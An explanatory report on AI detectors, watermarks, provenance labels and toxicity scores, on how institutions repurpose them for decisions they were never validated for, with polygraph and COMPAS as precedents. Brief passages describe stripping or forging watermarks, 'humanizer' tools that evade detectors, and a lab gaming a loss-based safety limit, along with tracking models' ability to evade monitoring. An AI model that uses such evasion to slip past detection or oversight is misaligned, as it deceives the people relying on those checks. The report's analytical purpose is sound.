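# Finding out which decisions will depend on an AI oversight signal before it is released

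## What is an AI oversight signal, and how does an institution come to depend on one?

An AI oversight signal is an output that a developer builds and releases to help people judge AI content or AI behaviour. Examples are a detector's reading of an essay, a label recording that a photograph passed through an AI editor, and a score for how abusive a comment is. An institution that uses the signal is called a deployer. A downstream decision is a decision about a person, text, image or system, made using the signal as an input. A university makes one when it opens a misconduct case partly because of a detector's reading.

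The developer may not have tested the signal for that sort of decision. A use is validated if there is evidence that the signal is accurate enough for it, on the relevant material and people. Repurposing is using a signal for a decision outside its validated uses. Repurposing sometimes works, but nobody has checked whether it does, and the person affected by the decision usually has no way of knowing this was never checked.

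### The main kinds of signal

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer adds to AI output as it is generated and that a matching detector can find. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the method for text. A language model writes one word at a time, and often several words would do equally well. After "The weather today was cold and", for example, the next word could be "overcast" or "grey". A model normally uses a random number to choose between such words, but a watermarking model uses a secret key combined with the few preceding words. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices match it.

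*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) describes the result of that check as a p-value, which is the probability of finding a pattern this strong in text that carries no watermark. A small p-value is strong evidence of a mark. Code and factual prose leave the model few free choices, so they carry weaker marks than stories do. Images, audio and video have more room for a mark than any text. Tools for the public give a simpler result. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, a user who uploads a picture to Gemini, Google's chatbot, learns only whether Gemini found a SynthID mark. The public detectors from Google, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok each cover only content from the company's own tools, according to EBU Spotlight (2026), a verification site of the European Broadcasting Union.

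Provenance metadata is signed information attached to a file about how it was made. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, and its records are called Content Credentials. Software bundles statements about the file with a cryptographic signature, and under C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification, a reader's trust in those statements depends on who signed them. The output is either a readable record or no record, so there is no probability to interpret, but a screenshot is enough to remove the record.

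AI-text classifiers, such as the one Pangram sells, work without a key. They infer AI authorship from the writing itself, including words and phrases that models overuse. Anthropic gives "quietly" as an example. The output is usually a score or a label. Because people use these words and phrases too, a classifier's maker cannot offer the kind of statistical guarantee against false alarms that a watermark's designer often can, a contrast that Susser and colleagues draw.

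Deepfake detectors apply the same idea to pictures, sound and video. Nvidia aims its Synthetic Video Detector at broadcasters, news agencies and content moderators. The tool analyses statistical traces common in generated video, then gives a score for each frame and an overall probability that the video is synthetic. EBU Spotlight had mixed results with the demonstration version.

Toxicity scores rate how abusive a text is. The best known come from Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has run since 2017. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that would probably drive people out of a discussion, and the service returns a number between 0 and 1. The number is hard to interpret because, as Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, it corresponds neither to how severe a comment is nor to how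 many human raters would object to it. Jigsaw scaled the scores against a collection of texts that was half toxic, unlike any real comment section. The scores count as an AI oversight signal because AI developers also adopted them to clean training data and to grade what their models write.

### From a score to a decision

Many of these outputs are numbers, while most decisions are yes or no. A threshold connects the two: it is the score above which the deployer treats a case as flagged. (For p-values the direction flips, and the deployer flags whatever falls below the line.)

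Suppose a university runs a detector over 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 100. The base rate, the share of all cases examined that have the property being tested for, is 10%. The detector flags 9 of the 900 human essays, so its false positive rate, the share of cases without the property that it flags, is 1%. It also misses 20 of the 100 AI essays. These are false negatives, cases that have the property but aren't flagged. A stricter threshold for flagging would wrongly flag fewer human essays but miss more AI essays. Whether that is better depends on what the university does with a flag. The university also needs to know the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that have the property, which depends on both the base rate and the detector.

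An oversight signal affects a person through several steps, which different people take. In this example, the signal is the score the detector gives an essay. The reading is the lecturer's interpretation of that score as "AI wrote this". The rule is the department policy that sends every such essay to a misconduct panel. The decision is the panel's choice to fail the essay, and the affected person is the student, who has to repeat the year. The developer controls the signal and can influence the reading through documentation, but the deployer controls the rule and the decision, and the people who write the rule may never have opened the documentation.

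People can misread a detection score even when the score is sound. Susser and colleagues imagine a professor who is told there is a 68% likelihood that an essay contains synthetic content, and they see a serious chance that the professor will conclude too confidently that the student cheated. People can make a worse mistake with a p-value. A p-value of 0.01 means that about one unmarked text in a hundred would show a pattern this strong, not that there is a 99% chance the text carries a watermark. To estimate the probability that a particular essay is watermarked, a deployer also needs the base rate.

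### How dependence forms

Perspective API is the best-documented case of institutions coming to rely on a signal, for reasons that had little to do with its accuracy. The service launched in 2017, after a surge in online abuse and in the same year that Germany passed a law requiring platforms to remove clearly illegal content. It was free, returned results in a tenth of a second and worked on text that hadn't been prepared. It also carried Google's name, and *The New York Times* adopted a moderation tool built with Jigsaw. At its peak, the service handled 500 million requests a day.

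Perspective's use then spread further because researchers built it into standard test suites for language models, so anyone who wanted results comparable with earlier ones had to use it too. Hartmann and colleagues classified 223 papers by how they used the tool. 83 papers evaluated Perspective itself, while the other 140 used it as a measuring instrument, 50 to study online discourse, 29 to filter training data and 61 to evaluate language models. Jigsaw had published guidance on thresholds, but those thresholds had been validated for particular collections of text and particular tasks. Researchers picked their own thresholds for each study and often did not report them.

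Dependence takes four forms, which differ mainly in who could catch an error before it does harm.

The mildest form of dependence is using the signal to sort cases for review. A newsroom, for example, runs a suspicious video through a detector to decide whether a journalist should spend an hour on it. EBU Spotlight recommends roughly this use, saying that a detector may be a good initial check but traditional verification still has to follow. A false positive wastes the journalist's hour, but a false negative is more dangerous because nobody may look at the video again.

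One side in a dispute can also use a signal as evidence against the other. How well this works depends on the safeguards around it. In court, lawyers have to explain the reading, experts can contest it, and a judge with no stake in the outcome supervises. Susser and colleagues observe that plagiarism cases have far fewer of these safeguards, even though enthusiasm for tools that produce such signals is among the greatest there.

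With an automatic trigger, software acts on the score without a person reviewing it first. A platform might block or label marked images at upload. Filtering training data with Perspective also works this way, removing text that scores above a threshold. Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides in advance how every case will be handled.

The last form is a value written into a rule or contract, such as a benchmark that defines a safe model by its toxicity score or a publishing agreement that forbids text with a detectable AI watermark. The parties have tied an obligation to a measurement that somebody else controls. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as the last day of its Perspective service and offers no direct help with migration. A rule that names a Perspective score may still be in force after that date, but nobody will be able to compute the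 score.

### The watermark in Claude's text

Text watermarks are at an earlier stage, and the one in Claude makes a good running example because institutions are only now starting to base decisions on it. Anthropic, the American company that develops Claude, announced in August 2026 that new models would watermark their text to comply with the EU's AI Act and a code of practice under it. The method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. Anthropic applies it worldwide, and the mark carries no information about the user. Search Engine Journal's *Claude's Watermark Confirms AI Output, Not Authorship* noted in mid-August that the company had not yet named any model that carried the mark. By December, the table on Anthropic's help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, listed nineteen.

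According to Anthropic, a detected mark shows that Claude was probably involved with the text at some point, but not that Claude was the author. People use Claude to proofread, translate, summarise and convert their own work, and the output can carry the mark. Someone may also have changed the text afterwards or pasted part of it into something else.

A human author's risk of being flagged depends on how many of the words Claude chose. If Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, only the corrections can carry the watermark, and there may be too few of them to detect. In a translation, Claude chooses every word, and Anthropic confirms that translations carry the watermark. If a student drafts an essay in Turkish and asks Claude to translate it into English, the argument is entirely the student's, but the text is as thoroughly watermarked as one Claude wrote from scratch. The detector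 is right that Claude produced the words, but for a panel asking whether the student did the work, the flag is a false positive. This error comes from using the flag to answer a different question, so testing how well the detector identifies Claude's words would not reveal it.

The same thing happens outside universities, with less at stake. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* warns communications staff that a press release they wrote themselves could pick up the mark when Claude tidies or translates it. A mark also doesn't imply that the law required one. Search Engine Journal reports that the European Commission's guidelines include AI translation, grammar correction and spellchecking among their examples of uses exempt from the marking duty.

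The absence of a mark shows very little about whether an AI wrote a passage. The passage may be too short, or someone may have paraphrased it heavily. An older Claude model may have written it before marking began. On six of the nineteen listed models, the mark may be unreliable when a developer changes the settings that control how the model samples words. Another company's model may also have written the passage, and Anthropic's key can't detect that.

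Anthropic's help page doesn't list forgery among the limitations of Claude's watermark, and it probably should. Search Engine Journal describes 2024 experiments in which ETH Zurich researchers queried watermarking models until they could imitate or remove the marks, for under $50 and with an average success rate above 80%. They did not test Claude's watermark, so how easily someone could forge it is still unknown.

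### Who may use the detector, and for what

Anyone can check a file for Claude's Content Credentials with the free tool on Anthropic's page *Check if a file was made with Claude*. The text detector, however, is in private preview. It is open to what Anthropic calls eligible organisations, such as regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups. Selected businesses that must check marks on their own Claude output can also use it. Anthropic plans to widen access over time, but Stellman (2026) notes in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people cannot yet test a text for the mark. The Turkish-speaking student cannot check the essay before handing it in, or repeat the check afterwards to contest the result.

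Anthropic's list consists of kinds of institution rather than decisions, and a single institution can use the same reading for very different decisions. Susser and colleagues give the example of a university, which could check whether AI generated a particular paper and charge the student with misconduct if so, or estimate how much of its students' work is AI-generated overall and redesign its assessments. A weak signal with a known error rate is good enough for the overall estimate, because the university can correct the total for the errors. It can't correct an individual misconduct charge this way, and an error there falls on one student. Both uses fit under "educational organisations", and the other entries cover a similar mix of uses. The decisions in this table are illustrations.

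| Organisation on the list | A use where one wrong reading costs little | A use where one wrong reading can cost a person a great deal |
|---|---|---|
| Educational organisation | Estimating how much coursework passes through Claude | Charging a student with misconduct |
| Media | Choosing which submissions an editor reads twice | Dropping a freelance writer |
| Law enforcement | Grouping scam letters that may share a source | Offering the mark as proof of who wrote a threat |
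| Independent researcher | Measuring AI text across thousands of web pages | Naming one author's article as AI-written |

Google's *SynthID Detector onboarding form* requires applicants to be active journalists or verification professionals and to apply from a corporate email address. These conditions establish who the applicant is, but not whether the newsroom will use a positive result to start checking a picture or to accuse the photographer.

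A dependency map supplies the missing information by recording who uses a signal, for which decision, by what rule, and with what consequence when the signal is wrong. For the Claude watermark, one entry might list a university's misconduct office as the user and whether to charge a student as the decision. The rule would be that any mark detected in coursework leads to a hearing, and the consequence of an error would be charging a student who had used Claude to translate their own draft.

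## Why can a signal that passes its tests fail in the decision it ends up serving?

People who design exams faced this problem long before AI detectors existed. Suppose a reading test accurately measures how well ten-year-olds read. Evidence of that accuracy is good support for a school using the scores to choose which children get extra help. It gives a school board little support for using them to decide which teachers to dismiss, because a class's scores also depend on which children are in the class.

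The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in a 1989 chapter, *Validity*, that validity belongs to the conclusions and actions people base on a score rather than to the test itself. Michael Kane, a specialist in educational measurement, turned this into a working method in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013). People who want to use a score write down each step of reasoning from the score to the decision, then look for evidence for each step, paying most attention to the doubtful ones. For an essay detector, the steps might be that a high score means the text has certain statistical features, that those features mean an AI chose the words, that this means the student broke the course rules, and that breaking them in this way deserves a fail. A developer's accuracy test usually covers only the steps up to whether an AI chose the words.

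The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), issued jointly by three American professional bodies, include the same principle. They say that a test developer should state how the scores are meant to be interpreted and used, and which population the test is for. If nobody has evaluated a common or likely interpretation, the developer should say so and strongly caution users about relying on it. A user who wants to interpret the scores in a new way has to justify doing so, with new evidence if necessary. The Standards don't bind AI developers, but they divide the work sensibly between developer and user. They also assume that the developer knows which uses are likely, since a developer who hasn't asked can't warn users about them.

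### One detector, three uses

A detector with fixed error rates can be reliable in one decision and unreliable in another purely because the base rates differ. The formula for the positive predictive value makes this visible:

positive predictive value = (d × b) ÷ (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Here d is the detection rate (of the cases that have the property, the share that the signal flags), f is the false positive rate and b is the base rate. The top of the fraction counts correct flags and the bottom counts all flags.

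Suppose an employer screens 10,000 job applications, 500 of them written by AI, with a detector that flags 95% of AI-written texts and 1% of human-written ones. It flags 475 of the AI-written applications and 95 of the 9,500 human-written ones, so 475 of 570 flags are correct, a positive predictive value of 83%. The employer can probably accept the 95 errors if a flag only means that the applicant has to do a short supervised writing task, but if a flag means rejection, 95 people lose a chance at the job because of the detector's mistake.

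Now suppose a media watchdog runs the same detector over 10,000 articles and plans to name the journalists whose work it flags. AI wrote 0.5% of these articles, or 50. On average the detector flags 47.5 of them, along with 99.5 of the 9,950 human-written ones. The positive predictive value is 32%, so about two in three accusations would be false. To get back to 83%, the watchdog would need a detector with a false positive rate of about 0.1%. The US National Research Council made the same kind of calculation in its 2003 report on the polygraph.

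The watchdog could also forget about names and estimate how much of the journalism AI wrote. Simply counting flags gives 147 in 10,000, or 1.47%, almost three times the true figure. But the share of flagged articles, p, mixes correct and false flags in known proportions: p = d × b + f × (1 − b). Solving for the base rate gives

b = (p − f) ÷ (d − f)

which here is (0.0147 − 0.01) ÷ (0.95 − 0.01), or 0.5%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978. The same 147 flags that would have produced about a hundred false accusations give the right total.

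The estimate is only right on average, and chance alone could put it anywhere from roughly 0.3% to 0.7%. It also depends on knowing the detector's error rates for this material, especially when AI text is rare. If the detector flags 1.5% of human articles but the watchdog assumes 1%, the estimate doubles to about 1%. In a collection where AI wrote 20% of the articles, the same mistake would only move the estimate to 20.4%.

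### What a watermark's p-value leaves out

A watermark detector gives a p-value, and the person reading it usually wants the probability that an AI wrote the text. The two are easy to confuse. Even Susser and colleagues, who define the p-value correctly, write at one point that the evidence indicates the probability that content is synthetic, and make this precise in a footnote.

A p-value measures only how rare such a pattern is in unmarked text. The detector calculates it from the text and the key alone, so it contains no information about how common watermarked texts are. Suppose a university flags every essay with a p-value below 0.01, and 100 of its 10,000 essays carry the mark. If the detector catches 95 of those, it will also flag about 99 unmarked essays, so only about half of the flags are correct. If 2,000 essays carry the mark, 96% of flags are correct at the same threshold and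 detection rate.

When a model freely composes a long text, the p-value can be as small as one in a billion. The base rate then hardly matters, because 10,000 unmarked essays would almost never produce such a result by chance. But the p-value is evidence only about whether the text carries the watermark. An essay that a student wrote and then translated with the model can carry a strong watermark, while text from another company's AI carries none that this key can detect.

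### How accurate are current detectors?

AI-text classifiers produce no such p-value, so a buyer has to rely on tests. Jabarian and Imas (2025) ran one of the more careful tests in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, covering product reviews, restaurant reviews, blogs, news, résumés and novels. Four language models then wrote counterparts of similar length and content. Jabarian and Imas ran both sets through three commercial detectors and an open-source one based on RoBERTa, an older language model.

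The table gives errors at two kinds of threshold. One was tuned for each detector and genre to separate the passages in this collection as well as possible. The other was the same number for every detector, such as 0.5. The ranges for the tuned thresholds cover the different genres and, for missed AI text, the four models as well. The figures for 0.5 pool all the genres.

| Detector | Human text flagged, tuned | AI text missed, tuned | Human text flagged at 0.5 | AI text missed at 0.5 |
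|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0–0.8% | 0–2% | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| OriginalityAI | 0–2.2% | 0–4.5% | 0.1% | 2.7–37% |
| GPTZero | 0–2.4% | 0–7% | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | 31–78% | 0.5–51% | 95% | 0.5–1.8% |

The commercial detectors did well, especially Pangram, but the threshold matters a great deal. With tuned thresholds, OriginalityAI missed at most 4.4% of Claude Opus 4's writing in any genre, but with a threshold of 0.5 it missed 37%. Buyers can't tune the threshold unless they build their own set of correctly labelled passages, so their miss rate may be closer to 37%.

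Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 192 human résumés at their tuned thresholds, but the audit can't exclude a false positive rate worse than the 1% in the hiring example. A detector that wrongly flags 1.6% of human résumés would still flag none of 192 about one time in twenty.

Performance fell on harder material. GPTZero missed up to 44% of AI-written news passages under 50 words, depending on which model wrote them. Jabarian and Imas also ran the AI passages through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites AI text to escape detection. GPTZero then missed around half or more in most genres, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages.

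Jabarian and Imas propose that institutions choose a detector by setting a policy cap, the highest false positive rate they will accept. The institution then adjusts each detector's threshold to stay below the cap on the relevant material and compares how much AI text each one misses. Pangram was the only detector that met a cap of 0.5% without losing much of its ability to catch AI text. This is a better way to choose than comparing headline accuracy, because the institution has to consider the harm of a false accusation first.

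The audit tested only passages written entirely by AI or entirely by people before they had chatbots. It included no human drafts polished by AI, a gap that matters for most real decisions. Jabarian and Imas also expected their results to become outdated, and AI companies have since replaced all four models they used.

### When the rules allow some AI

In *Watermark in the Classroom*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) simulated the mixed case by having small open models edit essays by native and non-native English speakers, with a watermark in the output. Their seven instructions ranged from correcting only spelling and grammar to expanding the essay. The researchers then considered a professor who permits grammar correction and flags every essay with a watermark p-value below 0.05.

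That threshold should flag about 5% of essays written without AI, and in the simulation it flagged 4%. But it also flagged 25.5% of the essays with permitted grammar correction. In a class of 200 students who all used the grammar tool and obeyed the rules, the professor would flag about 51. The detector was correct about these essays, since a model had chosen some of the words. But the p-value compares each essay with writing that had no AI help, so it doesn't separate permitted help from forbidden help, which is what the professor wants to do.

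To fix this, Xie and colleagues compare each new essay with essays that followed the rule. The professor could get these by running the permitted correction on essays written before chatbots. For each new essay, the professor counts how many of the n comparison essays have a p-value at least as low as the new essay's, adds one, and divides by n + 1. The professor flags the essay if the result is below 5%. For example, if 4 of 199 comparison essays have a p-value that low, the result is 5 ÷ 200, or 2.5%, and the essay is flagged. As long as the new essay comes from the same sort of students and assignments as the comparison essays, a student who followed the rule has at most a 5% chance of being flagged. In one run of the simulation, the method flagged 4.69% of the essays that followed the rule.

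Controlling false accusations this way means that some violations go undetected. When the rule allowed only grammar correction, the method caught almost every essay that a model had expanded, even with just 30 comparison essays. But it caught fewer than half of the essays where the model had also smoothed out awkward sentences, and larger comparison sets didn't help much. Help beyond what a professor permits becomes harder to detect as the professor permits more.

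The method can also be unfair to non-native speakers. The same grammar instruction changes more words in their essays, so those essays carry a stronger mark. With 385 comparison essays by native speakers and only five by non-native speakers, the method flagged 12.7% of non-native writers who had followed the rule. When Xie and colleagues gave more weight to comparison essays that resembled the non-native ones, the rate fell to between 6.4% and 9.7%, depending on how they calculated the weights.

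Real classrooms would be harder still. Students go back and forth with an AI as they write, whereas the simulation edited each finished essay once. The comparison essays should also come from the model the student used, but a professor usually won't know which model that was. The simulation also left out the separate problem of students who try to remove the mark.

### Measuring the whole instead of judging the item

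Because so much can go wrong when a watermark is used to judge a single essay, Susser and colleagues propose using watermarks mainly to measure AI content across a whole environment, such as a university, a music service or a scientific archive. They compare this with testing wastewater to track a disease through a town without testing each resident. A faint watermark on one song is poor grounds for removing the song or stopping its payments. But by combining faint watermarks across its catalogue, a streaming service could learn which genres are receiving large amounts of AI music and change its recommendations or payment rules.

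They also expect less evasion. A musician who could lose income has a reason to strip the mark from a song, but nobody has much reason to if the service only publishes a total. Stripping marks from enough songs to distort the total would be a lot of work.

Correcting for known error rates supports Susser and colleagues' case, since it turns unreliable individual flags into a usable total. They think watermarks have an advantage over wastewater here because the developer controls both how the mark is added and how it is detected, so detection is largely calibrated from the start. This is convincing for false positives, because the developer can calculate how often unmarked text will look marked, but less so for the detection rate, which depends on how much people rewrite the text afterwards. The total also leaves out content from models that add no mark, and an outsider can't calculate it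 without a representative sample from the platform, as Susser and colleagues acknowledge.

Many institutions, however, can't stop judging single items. An editor who receives a video an hour before the bulletin has to run it or leave it out, and a judge has to rule on the document in the case. A university that finds AI in 30% of its coursework can redesign its assessments for next year, but it still has to answer the lecturer who reported a particular student this week. Students and writers are already being accused of using AI.

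Acting on totals can hurt innocent people too. Susser and colleagues describe how arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers, stopped accepting computer science surveys and position papers that had not yet been peer reviewed, because AI-written ones were overwhelming its moderators. Researchers who write their own surveys could no longer post them there before peer review either. This harm is much milder than being falsely accused of cheating, but it affected every honest author of such papers.

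Susser and colleagues allow that measuring the whole could complement judging the item, but the two approaches work better together than their contrast suggests. One reason is that an estimate for the whole supplies a base rate, which the misconduct panel needs to work out how likely a flag is to be correct.

### Making the institution's rule an input

An institution that has to judge single items can at least use the detector to answer a better question. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia, 2026) develops this idea for academic publishing, starting from differences in the rules. In 2026, the large AI conference NeurIPS did not require authors to document AI language editing, but ICLR, another AI conference, required them to declare any use of a language model. An author who had a model tidy a paper and didn't mention it would have broken ICLR's rules but not NeurIPS's.

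They also compare two peer reviewers. One writes a full assessment and asks a model to correct the English, which most conferences allow. The other pastes a confidential manuscript into a public chatbot, which those conferences forbid, but writes every word of the review personally. A detector of AI text will rate the first review as more likely to be AI-written, although only the second reviewer broke the rules. A more accurate detector would do this more consistently.

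Policy-conditioned detection tests the hypothesis that a person worked in a way the applicable rule permits. Its inputs are the text, the field, the task, the person's role, the rule and any other evidence, such as a disclosure, an edit history or a log from an approved tool. The output is a report on the evidence, and it should include its own limits. For example, a report might include a 0.38 probability of prohibited drafting and a note that the estimate is weak for reviews under 300 words. The result can also be that there is too little evidence for an answer.

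Before it sees any cases, the institution also has to set the false positive rate it will tolerate, while nobody in particular stands to gain or lose. A worrying report leads first to a request for clarification, then to a request for a structured disclosure, then to a human investigation. The institution never sanctions anyone on the report alone. The accused person can read and dispute the report, whereas a bare score of 0.87, as Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia point out, would give them nothing to dispute.

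Even a signal that measures what the decision requires can flag more innocent people than guilty ones when the base rate of violations is low. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia give the example of a conference that receives 20,000 papers and where 1% of authors break the rule. A detector that catches 80% of violations with a 1% false positive rate would flag 160 guilty authors and 198 innocent ones.

The framework is still a proposal. The classroom simulation comes closest to carrying it out, because it uses the comparison essays to build the professor's rule into the threshold. The main difficulty is that the text often doesn't show how it was written. A review that a model expanded from the reviewer's own notes can read just like one the model wrote alone. To tell them apart, the conference needs drafts or logs, which expose how people think and work. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia themselves warn against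 recording reviewers' keystrokes. They prefer NeurIPS's arrangement, which lets reviewers use only a model the conference has approved, and only on certain papers. This creates a record without anyone watching the reviewer's computer.

They concede that plain AI detection is still right for some purposes, such as finding spam bots or enforcing a ban on all AI use. For other rules, a detector's developers can't validate its use on their own, because the deployer writes the rule and the developers have to find out what it is.

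### How a decision changes the signal

People often change their behavior once an institution attaches a decision to a signal, so an error rate that a developer measured beforehand may soon be wrong. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical regularity tends to break down when authorities use it for control, an idea now known as Goodhart's law. For example, people pay for "humanizers", tools that disguise AI-written text, because a detector's score has consequences.

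In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed over the same risk in a signal about AI systems. Developers train a language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts, and perplexity expresses that loss on another scale. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for doing tasks well.

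On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's perplexity figures. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Laboratories could adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A research measurement would then be used to set the terms of a commitment.

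Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the perplexity figures but noted that they cover only pretraining. Companies also divide text into pieces differently and train on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Mowshowitz suggested starting with trends within one company's models. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, called perplexity a natural metric to track and set limits around.

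Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, for instance for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objected to using it as the basis for a limit. In Messick's terms, the evidence supports using the score for research but not for setting a limit.

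Kaplan's argument, as detailed in the Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网, 2026), is that a limit on loss would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before its more capable o3 model. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability, against 149 for o3. Reinforcement learning largely explains the difference. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) credits it with much of o3's lead over GPT-4o, which had about the same loss as o3 but scored 127.

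Kaplan also expected laboratories to respond to a limit. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan argued that a company could change its training, at almost no cost, so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong. A company that reported honestly could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit wouldn't cover. Kaplan considers this route more dangerous because it may be more likely to produce models that stop doing what people intend. The limit could therefore increase the danger it was meant to contain. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

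These objections apply most strongly to a limit on loss alone, and Kaplan says Pachocki's proposal included other measurements. Kaplan wants laboratories to track three more things: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Gaming all of these would be harder than gaming one number. But if a high result on any of them could halt a company's work, the company would have a reason to keep that result low as well.

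## What happened when earlier signals were used beyond what they were validated for?

A limit tied to perplexity is still a proposal. In six older cases, however, institutions used a measurement outside the setting its makers had tested and based a different kind of decision on it. The bot scores among these cases closely resemble today's AI detectors, while the other cases are documented more extensively.

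### The polygraph

A polygraph records a person's heart rate, breathing and sweating while an examiner asks questions. The examiner then judges from the charts whether the person is lying. John Larson, a police officer in Berkeley, California, built an early one in 1921 for criminal investigations. Questions in these investigations concern a known event, such as whether the suspect took a file home yesterday, so it is clear what a truthful answer would be. Companies later used the device to check their employees' honesty, and security agencies used it to look for spies. Larson came to call it a Frankenstein's monster, as the historian Ken Alder recounts in *The Lie Detectors* (2007).

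Examiners who screen employees have no particular leak to ask about, so they have to ask a broader question, such as whether the employee has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person. A loyal employee who once said too much over dinner may not know the true answer, and may be nervous when responding.

In October 1999, after allegations of Chinese spying at a nuclear weapons laboratory, Congress made the US Department of Energy's polygraph programme compulsory and extended it to 13,000 people, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). The department then commissioned a scientific review, the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). The 57 studies the Council could use to estimate accuracy all involved specific incidents, mostly mock crimes, and only four added general questions like those used in screening. The Council concluded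 that polygraph tests about specific incidents can distinguish lies from truth at rates well above chance, though well below perfection, in people who haven't learned to beat them. It also concluded that this evidence doesn't justify using the test for screening.

To show what screening would involve, the Council imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test more accurate than the evidence supported, and compared two thresholds. The last row of the table follows from the Council's figures.

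| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to spare loyal staff |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.5% | 4.9% |

With the stricter threshold for failing someone, the test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but an examiner who passed everyone without a test would classify 99.9% correctly.

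The Council still saw some value in screening. No other technique had outperformed the polygraph, and the prospect of a test may deter spies from applying and prompt confessions. Those two benefits come from people's belief in the machine, so they don't depend much on its accuracy. The same belief can make an agency careless about its other checks. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while he was selling secrets to Moscow. The Council advised that if agencies used screening at all, a failed test should only trigger a detailed investigation and never justify action against an employee. Doctors use imperfect screening tests this way, but they usually have a more accurate follow-up test, which polygraph examiners lack.

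The Energy Department first proposed to keep its polygraph programme unchanged. It later cut the number of employees subject to testing from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 had already barred most private employers from testing applicants or staff. An employer investigating a particular loss, such as a theft, may ask an employee to take a test if the employee had access to the property and the employer has reasonable grounds for suspicion, but can't dismiss the employee on the result without other evidence. The Council later drew a similar distinction between investigating specific incidents and screening. However, the Act lets some security and pharmaceutical firms screen applicants, and it exempts public employers, so government agencies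 could keep screening for spies, where the base rate is lowest.

### COMPAS

COMPAS is a risk assessment that Northpointe (now equivant) built for corrections departments. It compares a person's criminal record and questionnaire answers with data on other offenders and gives scores from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending. A probation office can use the scores to decide how closely to supervise someone and what treatment to offer. Wisconsin's corrections department also put them in presentence reports, which judges read before sentencing.

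The new use made errors more harmful. If a probation office overestimates someone's risk, that person may have to attend counselling they don't need, but if a judge relies on the same overestimate, they may spend extra years in prison. Even a correct score can support opposite decisions. Unstable housing, for example, is a reason for a probation officer to offer help, but it can become a reason for a court to imprison someone.

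Tim Brennan, the founder of Northpointe, testified that he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing. *Machine Bias* (ProPublica, 2016) describes the case, in which Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. The prosecutor had agreed to recommend a year in county jail, but the judge saw Zilly's high COMPAS scores, rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison. After Brennan testified on appeal, the judge cut the sentence to 18 months and acknowledged that it would probably have been 18 months without COMPAS. Brennan had originally wanted to stay away from the courts, but he told the court he had softened because so many important decisions are made there.

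The leading case concerned Eric Loomis, who pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting but denied taking part in the shooting. COMPAS rated him high risk on all its scales. The judge mentioned the assessment when ruling out probation and, according to Cane, in *State v. Loomis*, gave the maximum sentence. Loomis argued that this violated due process, partly because Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret and nobody could check the score.

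In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously upheld Loomis's sentence. It held that a judge may consider a COMPAS risk score, for instance when deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, but may not let the score determine that decision. A judge also may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence.

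The court required five warnings in any presentence report that contains COMPAS scores. First, Northpointe keeps secret how the software calculates the scores. Second, the scores rest on group data, so they can't identify a particular high-risk individual. Third, nobody had validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population. Fourth, studies had questioned whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk. Fifth, Northpointe developed COMPAS for the corrections department's decisions after sentencing.

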